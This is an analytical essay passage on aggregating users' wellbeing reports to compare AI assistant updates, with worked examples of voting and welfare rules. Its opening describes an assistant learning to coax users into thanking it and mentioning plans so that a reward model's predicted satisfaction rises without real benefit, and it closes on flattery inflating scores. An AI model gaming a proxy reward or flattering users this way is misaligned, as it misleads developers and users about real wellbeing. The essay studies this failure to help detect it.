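Direct training can produce more flattery than choosing among finished versions, because it can go beyond any version the developer has tested. Delayed reports are a better target in principle but harder to use. Anderson and colleagues point out that longer delays make feedback scarcer and noisier, and make it harder to tell which replies were responsible for the result. Training therefore tends to rely on quicker substitutes.

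A reward model that predicts later life satisfaction from a conversation is one such substitute. Suppose it learns that people who thank the assistant and mention plans with friends tend to report higher satisfaction a month later. An assistant trained on its predictions could learn to prompt users to say thank you and talk about plans, whether or not they meet those friends. The predicted score would rise while actual satisfaction stayed the same. To detect this, the developer would have to keep surveying a random group of users a month later and leave their answers out of training.

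## Ways of combining reports that need less comparability

Keeping some answers out of training helps the developer check whether reports still track satisfaction, but it doesn't make one user's points comparable to another's. A mean adds points across users, so it needs them to be comparable even when every answer is honest. Other rules for combining answers avoid this addition or need less comparability to do it. The two updates from the discussion of scale use show how these rules differ.

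In that example, half the users were wide scorers, with a stretcher of 1.5, and half were narrow scorers, with a stretcher of 0.5. Update A raised the wide scorers' wellbeing by 4 points out of 100, and update B raised the narrow scorers' wellbeing by 8. A had the higher mean report, although B did twice as much good. Some rules also depend on people's starting wellbeing, so suppose that half of each group starts at 40 on the common scale and the other half at 80.

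| Quarter of users | Wellbeing now | Report now | Report with A | Report with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide scorers, badly off | 40 | 30 | 36 | 30 |
| Wide scorers, well off | 80 | 90 | 96 | 90 |
| Narrow scorers, badly off | 40 | 50 | 50 | 54 |
| Narrow scorers, well off | 80 | 70 | 70 | 74 |
| Mean | 60 | 60 | 63 | 62 |

Applied to these reports, the rules disagree:

| Rule | What it assumes | Better update |
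|---|---|---|
| Mean report | A point is worth the same for everyone | A |
| Rescale each person's answers to run from 0 to 1 across the options | The gap between best and worst option matters equally to everyone | Tie |
| Divide each person's answers by their usual spread | Everyone's wellbeing varies by the same amount | B, or A if answers contain typical errors |
| Median report | Reports put people's levels in the right order | B |
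| Share of users below 35 | 35 marks the same level for everyone | A |
| Share of users below 52 | 52 marks the same level for everyone | B |
| Product of gains over having no assistant | Each person's gains start from a meaningful zero | B |
| Average square root of reports | Points, levels and the zero mean the same for everyone | A |

### Rescaling each person's answers

Relative utilitarianism scores each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1, then adds up the scores across people. The three options here are A, B and the current assistant. Wide scorers give A a 1 and the other two a 0, while narrow scorers give B a 1 and the others a 0, so A and B tie. Tripling one person's answers would not change the result, so the developer needs no evidence about how people's units compare.

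But a user who barely notices the difference between the options counts as much as one whose life depends on it. The result also depends on which options the developer includes. Suppose a third update would raise wide scorers' reports by 12 points. A is then only halfway up their range, so it falls behind B, although nobody's view of A or B has changed. This violates the independence condition in Arrow's theorem. The rule also requires every user to rate every option, but in the developer's test each user tries only one.

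The developer could instead divide each person's answers by the standard deviation of their past answers. If everyone's wellbeing has a standard deviation of 10 points over time, wide scorers' reports have a standard deviation of 15 and narrow scorers' reports have one of 5. A's 6 points then equal 0.4 standard deviations and B's 4 points equal 0.8, so B's points correctly count for more.

Random error can undo this correction. If each answer also contains an error with a standard deviation of 16 points, as in the calibration studies, the two spreads become about 22 and 17. A is then worth 0.27 standard deviations and B only 0.24. Benjamin and colleagues' calibration questions avoid this problem because they separate a person's stretcher from their errors. Dividing by past spread also shrinks the gains of people whose lives really are more turbulent.

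### Medians, thresholds and products

The median, which some economists recommended in reply to Bond and Lang, requires only the order of people's levels. In the example it stays at 60 under A and rises to 64 under B, so B ranks higher. The reason is a poor one, because the median depends on the narrow scorers, whose answers cluster in the middle of the scale. B would have the same median even if it lowered the badly-off wide scorers from 30 to 0.

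A threshold rule counts the people below some line. Sen notes in *Poverty analysis should go beyond income level*, an extract from his Nobel lecture, that economists have traditionally measured poverty this way. If the line is 35, A leaves no users below it and B leaves a quarter. If the line is 52, A leaves half below it and B still leaves a quarter. The rule avoids comparing gains, but the line must still mark the same level of wellbeing for everyone, and here two people with a wellbeing of 40 report 30 and 50. Raising someone from 5 to 30 also doesn't change the count if the line is 35, so the easiest way to improve the count is to help people just below the line.

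The Nash rule multiplies people's gains together. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one reply worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1, so the rule favours the first reply.

Gains have to be measured from a starting point, which here is having no assistant. Suppose that losing the assistant would lower everyone's wellbeing by 8 points. The actual gains are then 12 points for wide scorers and 8 for narrow scorers under A, and 8 and 16 under B. Counting each group once, the products are 96 for A and 128 for B. The reported gains are 18 and 4 under A and 12 and 8 under B, so their products are 72 and 96. B leads by the same ratio in both cases, because a person's stretcher multiplies every option's product by the same factor. The rule therefore gives the right answer without comparing units between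 people.

The result now depends on the starting point instead of the unit. Suppose gains are measured from having no assistant, and losing it would lower wide scorers' ratings by 2 points and narrow scorers' by 20. The products would then be 120 for A and 56 for B, and A would win. If gains are measured from the current assistant, both products are zero, since each update leaves half the users where they were. One person who gains nothing makes the product zero, however much everyone else gains, and the rule gives no sensible answer when an option leaves people worse off than the starting point.

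### Giving more weight to low scores

Adding up square roots needs more comparability than the mean, since levels and the zero point also have to match. With reported scores, the average square root rises from 7.60 to 7.81 under A and to 7.73 under B. With common-scale wellbeing, it rises from 7.63 to 7.77 under A and to 7.89 under B. Favouring low scores therefore slightly increases A's advantage instead of correcting the developer's mistake, because badly-off wide scorers report lower scores than equally badly-off narrow scorers.

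A developer who wants such a rule also has to decide how much more a low score should count. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, put this question to 300 British people and got usable responses from 297. Participants read about five imaginary people with better or worse jobs, relationships and physical fitness, and estimated each one's life satisfaction. The median estimates were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

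Participants then decided whether to accept gambles on these lives. In the personal version, set in a medical context, they could keep a guaranteed outcome or risk a worse one for the chance of a better one. In the social version, they compared a policy that gave everyone the same life satisfaction with one that raised it for some people and lowered it for others. The policy would affect them too, but they didn't know whether they would gain or lose. The risk of the worse outcome started at one in two and fell in steps, to as low as one in a million, until the participant accepted the gamble.

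If a woman is indifferent between a guaranteed 6 and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of 4 and a three-in-four chance of 8, losing two points matters three times as much to her as gaining two. In gambles that didn't involve death, the median participant weighted losses 2.2 times as heavily as gains when choosing for themselves and 4 times as heavily when choosing for society. When choosing for society, 87% of participants showed some aversion to inequality, and its strength was unrelated to their politics.

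Cooper and colleagues used these choices to calculate a representative score for the UK, the level of life satisfaction that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. The plain mean was 7.45.

| Choices used | Average of participants' curves | Median participant's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to oneself | 6.99 | 6.80 |
| Policies for society | 6.53 | 5.69 |

The lowest figure is 1.8 points below the mean. To average the participants' curves, the researchers first had to put them in a common unit, so they gave every curve the same standard deviation across the UK population. This is the rescaling method again, and it gives each participant equal weight. The median doesn't require this step, but it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel.

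The figure of 1.8 points may be too high, because people tend to treat tiny probabilities as larger than they are. When Cooper and colleagues adjusted for a typical amount of this, the gaps shrank to between 0.30 and 0.74 points. The adjustment is uncertain because it extends earlier estimates to much smaller probabilities than anyone had tested.

The calculation also treats random error as inequality. Suppose everyone's true satisfaction is 6, but errors lead half to answer 4 and half to answer 8. The mean is still 6, but the representative score for someone who weights losses four times as heavily as gains falls to about 5.25. More than half of the variance in Benjamin and colleagues' life satisfaction data disappeared when they corrected for error and scale use, so some of the inequality in the British answers is probably not real. An AI developer targeting the representative score could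 raise it just by getting users to answer more carefully.

### Choosing a rule means choosing a unit

Caradonna and Raines show that several of these rules add up people's utilities and differ only in the common unit they use. They begin with a change that everyone considers an improvement and use it as the unit of measurement. For example, if an extra pound adds the same amount to a person's utility however many she already has, we can express her utility in pounds. If the same is true of everyone else, we can add everyone's utilities together.

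They then consider people choosing between lotteries over money prizes, where at least two measuring sticks are available:

- **Moving probability:** Move one percentage point of probability from the worst prize to the best. This raises each person's utility by a hundredth of the distance between those prizes. If it counts as one unit for everyone, everyone's range is 100 units, and the sum is relative utilitarianism. Moving probability between other prizes gives Harsanyi's weighted sums, with weights that depend on the prizes chosen.
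- **Scaling up chances:** Increase the chance of every prize except the worst by 1% of its current value. This raises each person's expected gain over the worst prize by 1%. If it counts as one unit for everyone, we have to add up the logarithms of people's gains, which ranks options in the same way as multiplying the gains. This is the Nash rule.

Caradonna and Raines prove that, when people's preferences are varied enough, the only other common units are combinations of these two. Someone who prefers the Nash rule to relative utilitarianism therefore takes a position on which change should count as the same amount for everyone. People's preferences can't determine which change that should be, and Caradonna and Raines don't suggest that any of the units measures what people feel. Sometimes no common unit exists, for example when no possible change would make everyone better off.

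The developer's choice between A and B is similar. A adds 6 points to wide scorers' reports, and B adds 4 points to the reports of equally many narrow scorers. B is therefore better exactly when a narrow scorer's point is worth more than 1.5 of a wide scorer's points. Taking the mean sets this exchange rate at 1. Rescaling to a common range sets it at exactly 1.5, which is why the updates tied. Dividing by past spread sets it at 3, or at 1.3 when answers contain typical errors. The true rate in this example is 3, but a developer who saw only the reports could not know that.

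### Accepting a range of units

The developer can prefer one option to another only if it comes out better at every exchange rate the evidence allows, rather than choosing a single rate. Sen proposed this approach, called partial comparability, for cases like Nero and the Romans, where we can compare people's gains and losses roughly but not exactly. He developed the mathematics in *Aggregation Quasi-Orderings*, a chapter of his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. A quasi-ordering is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked.

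Benjamin and colleagues estimated that 95% of stretchers are between 0.4 and 1.6. We get a person's change in wellbeing by dividing the change in their report by their stretcher. The worst case for a new version is therefore that everyone who gains has a stretcher of 1.6 and everyone who loses has one of 0.4. The version wins at every combination in the range only if:

total reported gains > 4 × total reported losses

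Suppose version F raises the answers of 90% of users by 0.30 points on the 0–10 scale and lowers those of the other 10% by 0.20. Compare it with the earlier case in which version B raises half the answers by 0.30 and lowers the other half by 0.20. For every 100 users, the totals are:

| | Version F | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported gains | 27 | 15 |
| Reported losses | 2 | 10 |
| Net change in wellbeing, worst case | 16.9 − 5.0 = +11.9 | 9.4 − 25.0 = −15.6 |
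| Net change in wellbeing, best case | 67.5 − 1.3 = +66.2 | 37.5 − 6.3 = +31.2 |
| Verdict | Better than the current version | Not ranked |

Updates A and B from the start of this section both beat the current assistant, since neither makes anyone worse off. But the method doesn't rank them against each other, because 6 points is less than four times 4 points.

Pivato (2010) explains in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that such a ranking is incomplete but covers more options than the Pareto principle does. The Pareto principle can't rank version F against the current version, because some users gain and others lose. Pivato argues that rough comparisons are enough for many policy decisions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. Small differences between versions of an AI assistant are harder to judge this way, because the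 gains and losses are often of similar size.

Better evidence about stretchers would settle more cases. It is very unlikely that everyone who gains has a stretcher of 1.6 and everyone who loses has one of 0.4. When half the users gain and half lose, a loser's point is worth at most about 1.6 times a gainer's, as in the earlier bell-curve calculation for version B. A version in which half the users gain 0.40 points and the other half lose 0.20 would therefore win, though it fails the stricter test.

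The method also needs the size of people's gains and losses, which the developer can't see directly because each user tries only one version. The developer could compare groups, such as users who were dissatisfied at the start, or have the same people try both versions. But group averages would hide losses within each group, and individual answers are noisy. The range of stretchers also leaves out 5% of people, and using it requires assuming that the new version doesn't change how anyone uses the scale.

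The same approach can handle disagreement about inequality. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) studies incomplete rankings for cases such as climate policy and pandemics, where people disagree about how much weight the worst-off should get. The developer could decide to release a version only if it did better at every degree of inequality aversion its users considered reasonable, though this would leave even more pairs unranked.

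### What to do when the ranking gives no answer

Two unranked options are not tied. Suppose an improved update A+ raises wide scorers' reports by 7 points instead of A's 6. A+ is clearly better than A, so if A and B were tied, A+ would beat B. But neither A nor A+ is ranked against B.

This matters if the developer treats unranked options as interchangeable. It could replace A+ with B, later replace B with A, and end up with a version clearly worse than the one it started with. Keeping the current version unless a new one is clearly better prevents this. The disadvantage is that the result depends on which version came first, since a developer choosing between A and B would keep whichever it started with.

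If users can have different versions of an AI, each can pick the one they prefer, and nobody has to compare one person's gain with another's. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward models instead of one. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, the reward models that score it higher should have 70% of the total weight. A developer could then show users a range of answers, let them choose the model that suits them, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight.

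These weights depend on how many people hold a view and leave out how much each person stands to gain. In the Pell Grant example, the grant would come up about one time in five under random selection, whether it was worth ten points or a thousand to the poorer students. Letting students choose would work better, as long as those who needed the grant knew to ask. Neither method helps with a decision that has to be the same for everyone, such as whether to release a model at all.

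The system could also defer to a person. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyses an AI assistant that can act, do nothing, or propose an action that a person may reject. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 points to her or to lose her 10. Acting and doing nothing are both worth 0 on average. If she can always tell whether the action is good, deferring is worth 5, because she accepts only good actions. If she is wrong one time in five, deferring is worth 3. But if the assistant is certain that the action is good, it expects 10 points from acting and only 8 from deferring, so it has no reason to ask her. This is why Benavoli and colleagues want AI systems to represent their own uncertainty about what people want.

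They also want to let people say when two options can't be compared. Someone who has to choose anyway may pick differently each time, and a system that assumes she has a complete ranking will treat the variation as error.

Deferring works in this example because the person knows something that the assistant doesn't. But a manager at the AI company doesn't know whether a narrow scorer's point is worth 1.5 of a wide scorer's points. If she guesses, deferring to her is worth 0 on average, the same as doing nothing. Letting her decide may still make sense, because she can consider evidence beyond the survey and take responsibility for the outcome.

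### Using reports as a constraint or a warning

The developer can also optimize for something else, such as how often the assistant completes a task correctly, and require that reported wellbeing not fall by more than a set amount in any group. This constraint doesn't let one group's gain offset another's loss, although averaging within a group still adds up different people's scores.

Such a constraint is hard to enforce for small groups. With 1,000 answers per version from a group and a standard deviation of two points, the developer can reliably detect a fall only if it is about 0.25 points or larger. If it tests 20 separate groups at the 5% level and none has changed, it still has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It could instead require evidence that no group's mean has fallen by more than 0.1 points, but this would take roughly 5,000 answers per version from each group.

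A constraint can have absolute priority, so that no benefit elsewhere justifies breaking it. Benavoli and colleagues recommend giving instructions to shut down this priority over any amount of useful work. Such a rule suits a shutdown button because a person has either pressed it or not. With a noisy average, the developer could give up a large benefit to avoid a tiny fall that may not be real. Cooper and colleagues favour firm limits for matters such as human rights. They also recommend that humans supervise any AI system that relies on their wellbeing curves.

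Constraints also create less pressure to raise the reports than maximization does, because higher reports make no difference once a version has passed. But some pressure remains. If ten versions fail and the developer keeps adjusting until the eleventh passes, the eleventh may have passed through flattery.

A developer can use wellbeing reports only as a warning. When scores fall, its staff interview users and read conversations, with users' consent, before deciding what to do. The reports then only have to be good enough to show where to look. This depends on staff acting on what they find, which OpenAI didn't do when some testers had doubts about its flattering GPT-4o update. Flattery can also raise people's scores, so the developer should investigate unexplained rises too.
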